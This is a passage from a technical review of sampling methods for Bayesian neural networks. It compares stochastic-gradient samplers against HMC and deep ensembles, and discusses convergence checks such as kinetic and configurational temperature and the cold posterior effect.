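| | pSMILE | −0.771 | 77.32% | 0.311 |

On the ResNet-18, cyclical SGLD had slightly better LPPD and accuracy than pSMILE and the same Brier score, but the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated experiments. Cyclical SGLD also ran somewhat longer, because the experimenters added its exploration phases to the sampling budget. These results suggest that cyclical SGLD, an older sampler, works about as well as pSMILE once it starts from trained networks.

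pSMILE came first on the vision transformer, but it depended heavily on the step size. Its LPPD was −0.771 at an initial step of 0.15, −0.893 at 0.10 and −1.059 at 0.20, which is worse than the deep ensemble. The table reports the step size with the best LPPD for each method and gives no standard deviations, so the lead of 0.011 over cyclical SGLD is not secure.

The robustness result reversed for a small language model with 10.8 million weights. pSMILE nearly matched or beat the deep ensemble at step sizes spanning a factor of 1,000, whereas SGHMC failed at the largest step size. But at its best step size, SGHMC predicted text slightly better than pSMILE, with a perplexity of 4.26 against 4.30 (lower is better). Sampling took 2.6 times as long as training for this model and about 1.1 times as long for the ResNet-18.

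The comparison with deep ensembles gives sampling an advantage. The ResNet-18 deep ensemble contains eight networks, while each sampler starts from eight trained networks, uses roughly twice the computation and averages the predictions of 800 networks. A deep ensemble of 16 or 17 networks would have been a fairer comparison. The starting networks were also weak. Their average accuracy was 85.4%, while a well-trained ResNet-18 usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training that a sampling run provides.

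### Keeping mini-batch noise a small share of the total

Zambon and colleagues also measure the noise in each weight's gradient, but they use the measurements to choose masses. Their method, pseudo-Langevin dynamics, starts from the Langevin thermostat with friction $\gamma$ and temperature $T$. Let $V_i$ be the variance of the mini-batch noise for weight $i$. Its share of the noise required in half a step is

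$$r_i = \frac{h^2V_i}{4\,(1 - e^{-\gamma h})\,m_iT}.$$

The masses do not affect the distribution of the weights, so the program can choose $m_i$ to make $r_i$ small. With $r_i = 0.03$, for example, the mini-batches supply 3% of the required noise and the program injects the other 97%. Weights with noisy gradients get large masses and move slowly. From time to time, the program remeasures the variances on a series of mini-batches. If a weight's share has risen above a set limit, the program increases its mass and draws a new momentum for it.

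Like SGHMC with a noise estimate, the method subtracts the estimated mini-batch noise from the noise it injects. Keeping the mini-batches' share of the required noise small makes errors in the estimate less important. Zambon and colleagues argue that it also makes correlations between weights negligible, but their argument covers only pairs of weights, and many small correlations can add up. For example, if the average share is 3% and half the mini-batch noise is concentrated in 1% of the directions, after rescaling for the masses, those directions receive 1.5 times the required noise from the mini-batches alone, plus the injected 97%. Unless they exchange energy with the other directions, they run at about 2.5 times the intended temperature.

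The direct check is a comparison with HMC on artificial data, which consisted of strings of 100 plus and minus ones in ten classes, with five training examples per weight. For a network of 11,160 weights, the average loss, the squared size of the weights and the training error agreed with HMC to about 2% over a range of temperatures. The difference in loss grew slightly at low temperatures, where runs can get stuck.

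Zambon and colleagues then measured how far the weights moved in a given amount of computing time. HMC moved them farthest in the networks with 11,160 and 101,610 weights, because a graphics card can process these datasets in parallel. In the network with 1,006,110 weights, pseudo-Langevin dynamics moved them farthest, followed by preconditioned SGLD, which scales each weight's step by its recent gradients. HMC and SGHMC hardly moved them from their starting points.

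Two details limit what we can conclude from the largest test. Each mini-batch contained roughly 50,000 examples, 1% of about five million, which is as many as CIFAR-10's whole training set. The experimenters also required each approximate sampler's average loss to stay within 2% of HMC's, but HMC was a poor reference because it barely moved at this size.

They also used the sampler in place of training, starting the largest network from random weights. At a temperature of $10^{-7}$ for the averaged loss, the network overfitted, with an error rate of 1.4% on the training data and 17% on new data. The test error dropped sharply at a temperature of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and stayed near its minimum of 11.3% up to about $10^{-6}$. Adam reached 11.2% with early stopping, but its test error rose when training continued past that point. At a suitable temperature, the sampler's test error stayed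 low for as long as it ran.

Zambon and colleagues conclude that the sampler needs no validation data for early stopping. As with simmering, though, choosing the temperature may require held-out data. They say the useful temperature range spans several orders of magnitude, but the flat minimum they describe covers only a factor of five.

On MNIST, the lowest test error of a feedforward network averaged 1.89% for pseudo-Langevin dynamics and 1.87% for Adam. For a convolutional network, the figures were 0.82% for pseudo-Langevin dynamics, 0.79% for preconditioned SGLD and 0.62% for Adam. The convolutional result does not fit the abstract's claim of optimal generalisation regardless of architecture. But these are errors of single networks, and averaging many samples might give a lower error.

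### Visiting the mini-batches forwards and then backwards

The order of the mini-batches can also reduce the error. In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) divide the training data at random into $m$ batches, take one step with each, and then go through them in reverse order. They then repeat this with a new random division.

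Let $e_k$ be the difference between batch $k$'s gradient, scaled up to the whole dataset, and the full gradient. The batches together make up the whole dataset, so the errors $e_k$ add up to zero if the weights stay fixed. A single sweep still leaves an error in the final position, because an early gradient error has more time to move the weights than a late one. An error's effect on the final position is roughly proportional to the number of steps remaining.

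In the double sweep, batch $k$ has its turns at steps $k$ and $2m + 1 - k$. The steps remaining after its two turns add up to

$$(2m - k) + (k - 1) = 2m - 1,$$

which is the same for every batch. The total displacement is therefore proportional to $(2m-1)\sum_k e_k = 0$. This calculation ignores friction and the small changes in the errors as the weights move, which leave a smaller error.

Betancourt had noted the same cancellation and objected that the procedure amounts to a complicated full-batch integrator. Paulin and colleagues answer part of this objection by leaving out the accept-or-reject test. They can then collect weights after any step, rather than only at the end of a double sweep, as HMC requires.

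Each step uses the UBU scheme, which solves the drift, friction and injected noise exactly for half a step (U), applies a full-step kick from the mini-batch gradient (B), and repeats U. The combined method is called SMS-UBU. Paulin and colleagues prove that its bias falls with the square of the step size, whereas independently drawn mini-batches normally give a bias proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that the potential energy of every batch is convex, which is false for neural networks. The bound on the bias also grows with the number of batches $m$, as $m^{5/2}$ for small steps.

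To get closer to these conditions, they change the distribution. They first train a network and average its weights over the last few passes through the data, which tends to find a flat region. They then add a penalty

$$\frac{|w - w^*|^2}{2\rho^2}, \qquad \rho \approx 0.14,$$

which holds the sampler near the averaged weights $w^*$, and make any weight that strays more than $6\rho$ bounce back. The penalty adds a curvature of 50 in every direction, so it makes $U$ convex only where the most negative curvature is above −50. The sampler no longer aims at the posterior itself, even in principle. Paulin and colleagues run it around several independently trained networks to get a better approximation.

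They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, on photographs of people with blonde or brown hair, and on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. They trained for 20 passes through the data and then sampled for 40. The sampled ensembles were slightly more accurate than ensembles of the same number of trained or weight-averaged networks, and their predicted probabilities were clearly better. Sommer and Rügamer quote a larger CIFAR-10 test with 73 million weights, in which the average negative log probability of the correct class was 0.31 with SMS-UBU, compared with 0.56 with weight averaging.

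It is less clear that the backward sweep is responsible. In a one-dimensional test, UBU with ordinary reshuffling, which also uses every batch once per pass, was about as accurate as SMS-UBU. On Fashion-MNIST, the UBU methods did better than SGHMC and cyclical SGHMC, but only the UBU methods used the penalty that keeps the weights near $w^*$. Running SGHMC with the same penalty would show how much of the gain comes from staying close to a good network.

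### Objections and the cost of prediction

One objection that Sommer and Rügamer discuss is that nobody can be sure a sampler has reached its stationary distribution. They agree, and call sampling an approximate method that predicts better than its rivals. This defence is reasonable, but if the samples need not represent the posterior, the case for sampling depends on it predicting better at equal computation, and most of the experiments on larger networks do not test that.

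Another objection is that simpler approximations, such as fitting a Gaussian around one trained network, will always scale at least as well as sampling. Sommer and Rügamer reply that better predictions justify sampling when the computation is similar, and that samplers can use these approximations to find good starting points. Some of the simpler methods come with proofs that they recover important features of the posterior, but Sommer and Rügamer argue that these proofs rest on assumptions that often fail for neural networks. The convexity assumption behind SMS-UBU is open to the same criticism.

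Critics also doubt that anyone could store many copies of a model as large as GPT-5. Sommer and Rügamer reply that an organization able to train such a model can afford the storage, and that their proposal is mainly for much smaller networks. For large language models, they suggest sampling only a small set of added weights, as others have done with Llama 3. They accept that the benefit for open-ended text generation is still unclear.

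The most serious practical problem, which they raise themselves, is the amount of computation needed for prediction. They estimate that running every sampled network can make a prediction take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. That corresponds to about 10,000 network evaluations, compared with ten for a deep ensemble of ten networks.

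The SMILE experiments keep only every hundredth sample, which reduces the number of networks to store and evaluate. Sommer and Rügamer consider this thinning wasteful and recommend storing most or all of the samples, then compressing them into a small, informative set. For the ResNet-18, storing every sampling step from all eight runs would take about 3.6 terabytes at four bytes per weight, compared with 36 gigabytes for the 800 networks kept. Sommer and Rügamer call for research on compression methods but do not show that a small set keeps the advantage over deep ensembles. Until someone does, the ResNet-18's accuracy gain of 1.4 percentage points over the deep ensemble requires 100 times as many network evaluations per picture.

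## Whether the samplers reach the distribution they aim at

An ensemble can predict well even if its networks do not follow $e^{-U/T}$, so good predictions are only weak evidence of good sampling. Four errors can lead to the wrong distribution:

- The motion may not be ergodic, in which case even an endless trajectory misses part of the distribution.
- Finite steps distort the distribution.
- Mini-batch noise heats the weights, usually by different amounts in different directions.
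- The run may end before the weights have forgotten their starting point or visited enough of the distribution.

| Method | Non-ergodic motion | Finite step size | Mini-batch noise | Too short a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nosé–Hoover chain, full-batch | possible | yes | no | yes |
| HMC with its accept-or-reject test | rare | no | no | yes |
| Microcanonical Langevin, full-batch | no, with injected noise | yes | no | yes |
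| SGLD and SGHMC | no | yes | yes | yes |
| SGNHT | no, with injected noise | yes | corrects the average only | yes |

A full-batch Nosé–Hoover chain such as simmering's therefore avoids only the mini-batch error. HMC avoids more sources of error, but it can still be non-ergodic in special cases. If $U$ is a round quadratic bowl and every trajectory lasts exactly half an oscillation, the weights jump from $w$ to $-w$ and back forever, whatever their momenta. Varying the trajectory length prevents this.

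A user can partly separate the errors by changing one setting at a time. A larger batch reduces only the mini-batch error, while a smaller step reduces both the mini-batch error and the finite-step error. A longer run helps if the motion is ergodic, but slow ergodic motion can look just like non-ergodic motion. At $T = 1$, the probability density at the top of a barrier of height 20 is about 500 million times lower than at its foot, so a trajectory could easily spend the whole run on one side.

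### Energy and kinetic temperature

The extended energy of a Nosé–Hoover chain only shows whether the integration is accurate. It stays constant even if the trajectory is trapped or the run is far too short to sample the target distribution.

The kinetic temperature is the average of $p_i^2/m_i$ over the weights, which should equal $T$. Wenzel and colleagues measure it separately for each array of weights, because its exact distribution is known. A single reading from $N$ weights has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 4.5% for 1,000 weights and 0.14% for a million, so one reading would usually not reveal that an array of 1,000 weights is running 5% too hot.

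A correct kinetic temperature does not prove that the weights are sampled correctly, because the momenta are independent of the weights in the canonical distribution. A faulty program that drew perfect momenta at every step but never moved the weights would still show the correct temperature. Less extreme failures of this kind happen in practice. With a friction of 1, the momenta settle in about one unit of time, but the weights take about 100 units to settle in a direction of curvature 0.01. Thermostats make kinetic temperature an even weaker check, because they adjust the friction until the kinetic energy is right.

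Checking the momenta can also miss the finite-step error. In the earlier example of an oscillator with fresh momenta at every Verlet step, the variance of the weight is 33% too large at $h\omega = 1$, but the variance of the momenta at the end of each step is exactly right. Halfway through the step, the variance of the momenta is also 33% too large, so the result of the check depends on when the program reads them.

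### Configurational temperature

The configurational temperature tests the weights themselves. For every weight, the canonical distribution satisfies

$$\Big\langle w_i\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_i}\Big\rangle = T,$$

where the brackets denote an average over the distribution. The proof is an integration by parts:

$$\int w_i\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_i}\,e^{-U/T}\,dw = -T\int w_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}e^{-U/T}\,dw = T\int e^{-U/T}\,dw.$$

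The last step requires $e^{-U/T}$ to vanish fast enough at large weights. Simmering's losses do not meet this condition because they have no penalty on large weights. For example, the loss has zero slope with respect to an incoming weight of an inactive ReLU unit, so the average for that weight is zero at any temperature.

*Numerical Investigations of Phase Transitions in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) uses the same quantity in particle physics, only to test whether a simulation samples the intended distribution. This quantity is particularly useful for SGLD, which has no momenta. Averaging it separately for each weight can also reveal unequal heating that cancels out in the overall average.

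*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) reports that configurational estimates are noisier than kinetic ones and sometimes fall below zero at low temperatures. For example, if $U$ is quadratic and a weight fluctuates around 1 in a direction of curvature 400, a single reading of $w_i\,\partial U/\partial w_i$ has a standard deviation of about 20 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.01$ the standard deviation is about 2, which is 200 times the temperature being measured. Subtracting a fixed value near the weight's mean from $w_i$ removes most of this noise, and it doesn't change the expected result because $\partial U/\partial w_i$ averages to zero.

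Wenzel and colleagues applied both temperature checks at $T = 1$ to a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and to a CNN-LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They tested their sampler with and without two refinements: separate masses for each layer and a step size that repeatedly shrinks. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Refinements | Kinetic readings inside the 99% interval | Configurational temperature | Accuracy |
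|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | both | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% |
| ResNet-20 | masses only | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-20 | neither | 67.6% | 1.70 | 86.9% |
| Text classifier | both | 95.4% | 0.99 | 82.0% |
| Text classifier | shrinking step only | 76.1% | 1.01 | 51.3% |
| Text classifier | neither | 38.4% | 1.01 | 50.0% |

The ResNet-20 with masses only has almost the best accuracy, even though it samples poorly. With both refinements, its kinetic temperatures are correct, but its configurational temperature is still about five standard errors below 1. Wenzel and colleagues measured these temperatures at the end of each cycle, when the step size had shrunk to zero. The momenta may have settled by then while the weights still reflected the earlier, larger steps.

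On the text classifier, the configurational temperature is close to 1 even when the network's predictions are no better than chance. This is probably because the prior dominates $U$ for this network, as *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) found. When a Gaussian prior dominates, a value near 1 mainly confirms that the weights have the prior's spread, as they would in a network that had learned nothing.

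The kinetic and configurational temperatures can both be correct even when the distribution is wrong. For example, an oscillator with $U = w^2/2$ and a constant total energy of 1 has both temperatures exactly equal to 1. But $|w|$ never exceeds $\sqrt 2$, and the canonical distribution at that temperature has 16% of its probability beyond that. A trajectory confined to one of two deep wells would also give the correct temperatures.

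### Agreement between runs

Another check is to start several runs in different places and see whether they agree. The usual measure, $\hat R$, compares the variance $V_b$ of the runs' averages with the typical variance $V_w$ within a run. In the version that Izmailov and colleagues use, for $K$ long runs,

$$\hat R \approx 1 + \frac{K+1}{K}\,\frac{V_b}{V_w}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement. With three runs, $\hat R = 1.1$ means the runs' averages differ by about 27% of the standard deviation within a run.

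Whether runs appear to have converged depends on which quantity is compared across them. A layer of 50 hidden units has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ equivalent orderings, and no run can visit them all. Two runs may therefore have different individual weights but make identical predictions. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) avoids this problem by computing $\hat R$ for the posterior density, which does not depend on the ordering. However, two runs in quite different regions can have similar densities.

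Requiring runs to agree on their predictions may also be too strict. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) argues that the good regions are disconnected in a network's earlier layers, so separate runs need not converge to the same function. For MILE, Sommer and colleagues instead split each run into four parts and compare them. This can show that a run has settled, but not whether it has settled in the right place. They acknowledge that short runs, trained starting points and the lack of an accept-or-reject test together bias the sampled distribution.

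Comparing runs does not reveal an error that they all share. If mini-batch noise heats every run to $T = 1.5$, the runs can still agree perfectly. Their starting points can also share an error. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), the runs started from four trained networks that all underestimated the noise in the data. Runs of NUTS, the self-tuning version of HMC, rose to the same estimate, while runs of a sampler called Boomerang moved only part of the way. Without the NUTS runs for comparison, it would have been harder to tell that the Boomerang estimates were too low.

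### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues tried to sample a network's posterior as accurately as they could, however much computation it took. They ran full-batch HMC, with its accept-or-reject test, on 512 Google TPU chips. Their main network was a ResNet-20 fitted to 40,960 CIFAR-10 images at $T = 1$. Each trajectory lasted a quarter of the period with which the weights would oscillate under the prior alone. At a step size of $10^{-5}$, a trajectory took 70,248 gradient evaluations and about an hour.

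Each of the three runs discarded 50 samples and kept 240. Altogether they needed more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

The runs agreed much better on predictions than on weights. $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. It was also low for most weights, but for some it was so large that the runs were clearly sampling different distributions. The low values for weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because most weights had about the same spread as the prior, and a run can reproduce that spread without finding the right combinations of weights.

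Izmailov and colleagues then used the HMC predictions as a reference for other methods. The table gives the share of test pictures for which each method chose the same class as HMC. It also gives the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, averaged over pictures. The HMC row compares one HMC run with the other two combined.

| Method | Accuracy | Same class as HMC | Total variation |
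|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one run against two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| One conventionally trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The mini-batch samplers were only slightly closer to HMC than the deep ensemble was, although the ensemble does not try to sample the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues write that deep ensembles beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for CIFAR-10, but in their own figures the two samplers do slightly better. They tuned the SGHMC variants for validation accuracy, so other settings might have come closer to HMC.

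The HMC row shows that the reference itself has an appreciable error. One run's predicted class differed from that of the other two for 6% of the pictures, so three runs of this length do not determine the posterior's predictions exactly. Sommer and Rügamer add that computing limits restricted the study to a few sequential runs, and that newer work on the same kinds of network emphasizes parallel exploration more.

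Reference samples are more reliable on smaller problems. Wenzel and colleagues compared their mini-batch sampler with HMC on networks with up to three layers of 10 units and 100 training points. The two samplers' predictions nearly matched, with a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence of around 0.001 or less. But HMC was inefficient in the deeper networks at temperatures below 0.05, where 2,500 samples could be equivalent to as few as 189 independent ones. Pseudo-Langevin dynamics also agreed with HMC in a network small enough for HMC to explore.

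Samplers can be checked against exact answers on artificial distributions, but the results depend on the distribution's shape. On the elongated Gaussian, the preconditioned microcanonical sampler was far less accurate than the full-batch version. But when Sommer and colleagues tested it on a funnel-shaped distribution with strong, correlated gradient noise, its error was 0.004, the same as with full-batch gradients. SGLD and SGHMC had errors of 0.147 and 0.138.

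### Adding an exact test to mini-batch sampling

HMC removes its finite-step error with an accept-or-reject test. *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients* (Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin, 2021) proves that the usual form of SGHMC, a mini-batch sampler, cannot use such a test, because the test would reject every step.

For a random step, the test needs the probability of the reverse step, which starts at the new weights with the momentum reversed. In the form they analyse, SGHMC with unit masses updates the weights by $w_{n+1} = w_n + h\,p_{n+1}$. The reverse step must end with momentum $-p_n$, so it requires $w_n = w_{n+1} - h\,p_n$. Both equations hold only if $p_n = p_{n+1}$, which has probability zero because of the injected noise. This holds at every step size, however accurate the trajectory. Samplers with a cyclical step size have the same problem even with a better integrator,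 because their steps shrink during a cycle and would have to grow on the way back.

Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin recommend an older integrator that applies a half-step of friction and noise, one leapfrog step, and another half-step of friction and noise. The reverse path is then always possible, and the acceptance probability depends only on the energy error of the leapfrog step. The program can also postpone the acceptance test because the intermediate values of $U$ cancel. For example, it might make ten passes with mini-batch gradients and then one more to compute the exact $U$ at the end.

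They tried this on a ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and mini-batches of 125. They computed the acceptance probability every ten passes but did not use it to reject anything. It was close to 1 only at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the lowest of the four they report, where each step is 100 times shorter than at the highest, 0.01. They also randomly altered the training images, as is common, which may have added to the energy errors.

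The test is so strict because a gradient error $e_i$ changes the kinetic energy of weight $i$ by roughly $-h\,p_ie_i$, with no compensating change in $U$. Over $n$ steps and $N$ weights, these changes have a total variance of about $nNh^2\sigma^2T$. For reasonable acceptance, this variance must be at most about $T^2$. With a million weights, $\sigma = 10$, $T = 1$ and one pass of 400 steps, $h$ can be at most about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. At a friction of 1, mini-batch noise would then raise the temperature by only 0.025%, so a user who could tolerate a 5% rise could take steps 200 times as large.

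The calculation supports Sommer and Rügamer's view that exact correction is disproportionately inefficient in large networks. They cite Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin in support, but Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin concluded that users should "demand correctness" from samplers.

### Testing samplers near a known solution

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) argue that sampling the whole posterior is the wrong standard for large networks. They propose testing instead whether a sampler correctly explores the region around one trained network.

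The test measures the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Around a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value grows roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$. For a quadratic minimum in $N$ weights, $\lambda = N/2$. If the minimum is flat along whole curves or surfaces, $\lambda$ is smaller. For example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is lowest wherever either weight is zero. Where those two lines cross, $\lambda$ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a quadratic minimum in two weights.

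A sampler can estimate $\lambda$ from the average energy:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\langle U\rangle - U(w_0)}{T},$$

where $w_0$ is the minimum and $U$ is the loss summed over the data. For a quadratic minimum, this is the earlier result that each direction holds an average potential energy of $T/2$. The theory requires $T$ to grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples, so the test does not use the Bayesian temperature of 1. A penalty on distance from $w_0$ keeps the sampler nearby.

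Hitchcock and Hoogland use deep linear networks, for which the right answer is known. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in turn. They can represent only linear functions, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so their minima are far from quadratic. For two 100-by-100 matrices that should multiply to zero, a published formula gives a smallest $\lambda$ of 3,750, compared with 10,000 for a quadratic minimum in 20,000 weights.

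Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD, SGHMC, SGNHT and two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size for each weight, one based on the optimiser RMSProp and the other on Adam. The networks at the most degenerate minima had up to about 100 million weights. The adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. At some step sizes, plain SGLD was right on average, but many of its runs diverged. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because it fails obviously when the step is too large, while the Adam version gets worse gradually.

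The ranking depends partly on the kind of minimum. At less degenerate minima, in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, SGLD was accurate and the adaptive versions overestimated $\lambda$. The test also measures only one average energy, so a sampler could get $\lambda$ right while being too hot in some directions and too cold in others, or because its excess heat made up for slow exploration. Every sampler was right on average at some step size, but this is weak evidence that it sampled correctly at that step size. The RMSProp version also belongs to the adaptive family that Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang criticise for sampling the wrong distribution.

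Hitchcock and Hoogland's case against global sampling starts from the proofs that SGLD converges, which generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the weights. In a deep linear network with $k$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2k$, so the gradient can grow faster than that. For example, with a single weight $w$ and $U = w^4/4$, a gradient step of size $h$ changes $w$ to $w(1 - hw^2)$, which is farther from zero if $hw^2 > 2$. At $h = 0.01$, a weight whose magnitude exceeds about 14 can therefore overshoot by more at every step.

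This is a good reason to distrust the existing proofs for such networks, but it does not show that global sampling is impossible. HMC's acceptance test would reject the runaway steps, and a program can limit the size of each step. Hitchcock and Hoogland also have no proof that local sampling works and call its success an open theoretical problem. They note that deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy found in other networks.

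### Exactness or coverage

Sommer and Rügamer consider the finite-step error minor and think exactness matters less than coverage. The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues offers some support. In runs of 50 iterations without the test, raising the step size from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ cut the proportion of proposals that would have passed it from 72% to 22%. The average log probability of the correct class fell only from −0.331 to −0.341, and each trajectory took a tenth of the computation.

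Sampling closer to the posterior does not guarantee better predictions either, so someone who only wants accurate predictions has little reason to insist on exact sampling. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC was 70.9% accurate, the deep ensemble 77.0% and SGLD 78.8%.

The opposing view is that the spread of a biased sampler's samples has no defined meaning. A 90% interval from the posterior follows from a stated prior and likelihood, but an interval from a biased sampler also depends on the step size, the batch size and the length of the run. If the user tunes those settings on held-out data, the spread partly reflects the tuning. The user can still test the intervals on held-out data, but good results may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs, where uncertainty estimates matter most.

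This objection holds even if several runs each sample their own region perfectly. An ensemble with the same number of networks from each run weights the regions equally, whereas the posterior weights each region by its total probability. If two regions differ by 5 in free energy at $T = 1$, the one with lower free energy should count about 150 times as much as the other. With a million weights, a difference of 5 is a hundred-thousandth of the typical height of $U$ above its minimum.

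I would therefore accept a small, measured bias in exchange for better exploration, but would not call the result a posterior without evidence that the bias is small.

A controlled comparison could settle how small it is. Experimenters would choose networks small enough for several long NUTS runs to agree on their predictions, give each sampler the same number of gradient evaluations, and measure how far its predictions are from the NUTS predictions. They would vary the step size, batch size, run length and number of starting points separately, and choose each sampler's settings without looking at the NUTS predictions.

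If extra starting points reduced the distance much more than smaller steps or larger batches did, Sommer and Rügamer would be right about those networks. If the distance stopped shrinking as starting points were added, the remaining error would come from biased sampling or from the wrong weighting of regions. The experimenters would need to repeat the comparison with several computing budgets, because larger budgets favour exact methods, as *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) points out. They would also need to repeat it on networks of increasing size, to see whether the relative sizes of the errors change before HMC becomes too slow to serve as a reference.

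## Which temperature and which prior to sample

The user defines the target distribution by choosing the loss, the prior and the temperature, so even an accurate sampler can sample a distribution the user didn't want. Published experiments use temperatures from 0.00000005 to 1, though much of that range comes from differences in how programs define the loss.

### Converting a loss temperature to a posterior temperature

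Suppose the code averages the negative log probabilities $\ell_i$ of the correct answers over $n$ training examples. Then

$$e^{-L/T} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\Big),$$

so a loss temperature of $T$ is a posterior temperature of $nT$. For a sum of squared errors with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the negative log-likelihood is the sum divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The posterior temperature is then $T/(2\sigma^2)$, or $nT/(2\sigma^2)$ if the code averages the squared errors.

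Sampling at $T = 1$ gives the Bayesian posterior only if the loss is the full negative log posterior. Babayan and colleagues identify $T = 1$ with the posterior, but they average their loss over 10,000 handwritten digits, so $T = 1$ in the code would be a posterior temperature of 10,000.

Neither they nor Zambon and colleagues report posterior temperatures, so the last column of the table is a new calculation from their settings. It assumes that simmering averages the cross-entropy over the examples, which is TensorFlow's default. For the sine, it uses the true noise of 0.1 without rescaling, because the program converts the network's outputs back to their original units before computing the error.

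| Run | Training examples | Temperature in the code | Posterior temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmering, Higgs | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Simmering, MNIST | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Simmering, Iris, from Adam | 112 | 0.1 | 11.2 |
| Simmering, Iris, random starts | 112 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Simmering, noisy sine (summed error) | 65 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Zambon, largest network, overfitted | 5.03 million | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.5 |
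| Zambon, largest network, test error drops | 5.03 million | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.0 |
| Zambon, FashionMNIST | 60,000 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.003 to 0.03 |

Simmering's classification temperatures differ by a factor of up to 1,000 in the code, but by a factor of 50 on the common scale. Putting the car-mileage runs on that scale requires a guess at the noise. If its standard deviation is 4 miles per gallon, the two runs that use only horsepower have temperatures of about 0.01 and 9, so the temperatures still don't cluster around one value. These figures are the thermostat's settings, and the colder runs were too short for the weights to spread as far as those settings imply.

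The result for Zambon's largest network is more suggestive, because overfitting stops almost exactly at the Bayesian temperature. But the theory doesn't predict a sudden change at a posterior temperature of 1, and this is one network with one ratio of examples to weights. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the test error stayed steady at about 0.2 at posterior temperatures 30 to 300 times lower than the Bayesian one. The Bayesian temperature there would be about $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ in the code, which is above the reported range. A simple test would be to double the number of artificial examples. If the change is tied to a posterior temperature of 1, it should move to half the temperature in the code.

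### When the distribution has no finite total

A posterior temperature is also meaningful only if there is a posterior. Simmering's loss has no prior term, so the integral of $e^{-L/T}$ over the weights is infinite and $e^{-L/T}$ can't be normalized into a posterior. A long enough run therefore drifts towards ever larger weights.

In a network that classifies every training example correctly, the density even rises as the last layer's weights are scaled up, because this lowers the cross-entropy. ReLU networks also have directions in which the weights can change without changing the function. For example, a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by 10 if its outgoing weights are divided by 10.

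Simmering's car-mileage run from a random start lasted 80 units of time at $T = 1$ with unit masses. In that time, a weight moving at thermal speed in a flat direction could travel about 80 units, while starting values are typically below 1. In a run twice as long, it could travel twice as far. The spread of such an ensemble therefore depends partly on when the user stops, not only on the data and the loss. In the short, cold runs, the weights hardly drift, so the ensemble depends heavily on where it started.

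Babayan and colleagues describe the entropy as a regulariser whose strength is the temperature. But entropy only measures how many weight settings there are, and infinitely many lie far from the origin, so it pushes the weights outwards and can't keep them near the origin.

Zambon and colleagues add a penalty on squared weights to keep the weights from diffusing "in an uncontrolled way". For their largest network, the penalty at a posterior temperature of 1 equals a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Wenzel and colleagues likewise specify a proper prior, meaning one with a finite integral. The likelihood of a classifier never exceeds 1, so a proper prior guarantees a proper posterior at $T = 1$.

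### The cold posterior effect

If the prior and likelihood are right, the posterior at $T = 1$ should give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues found that it did not when they sampled their ResNet-20 and their film-review classifier at a range of temperatures, with a standard normal prior on every weight. Each ResNet-20 run made 1,500 passes through the data and yielded 27 networks.

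At $T = 1$ the ResNet-20 ensemble was about 88% accurate, compared with 92% for one network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Accuracy and cross-entropy improved clearly below $T = 0.1$, and at $T = 0.0001$ the ensemble still beat the single network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. "How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" named this improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

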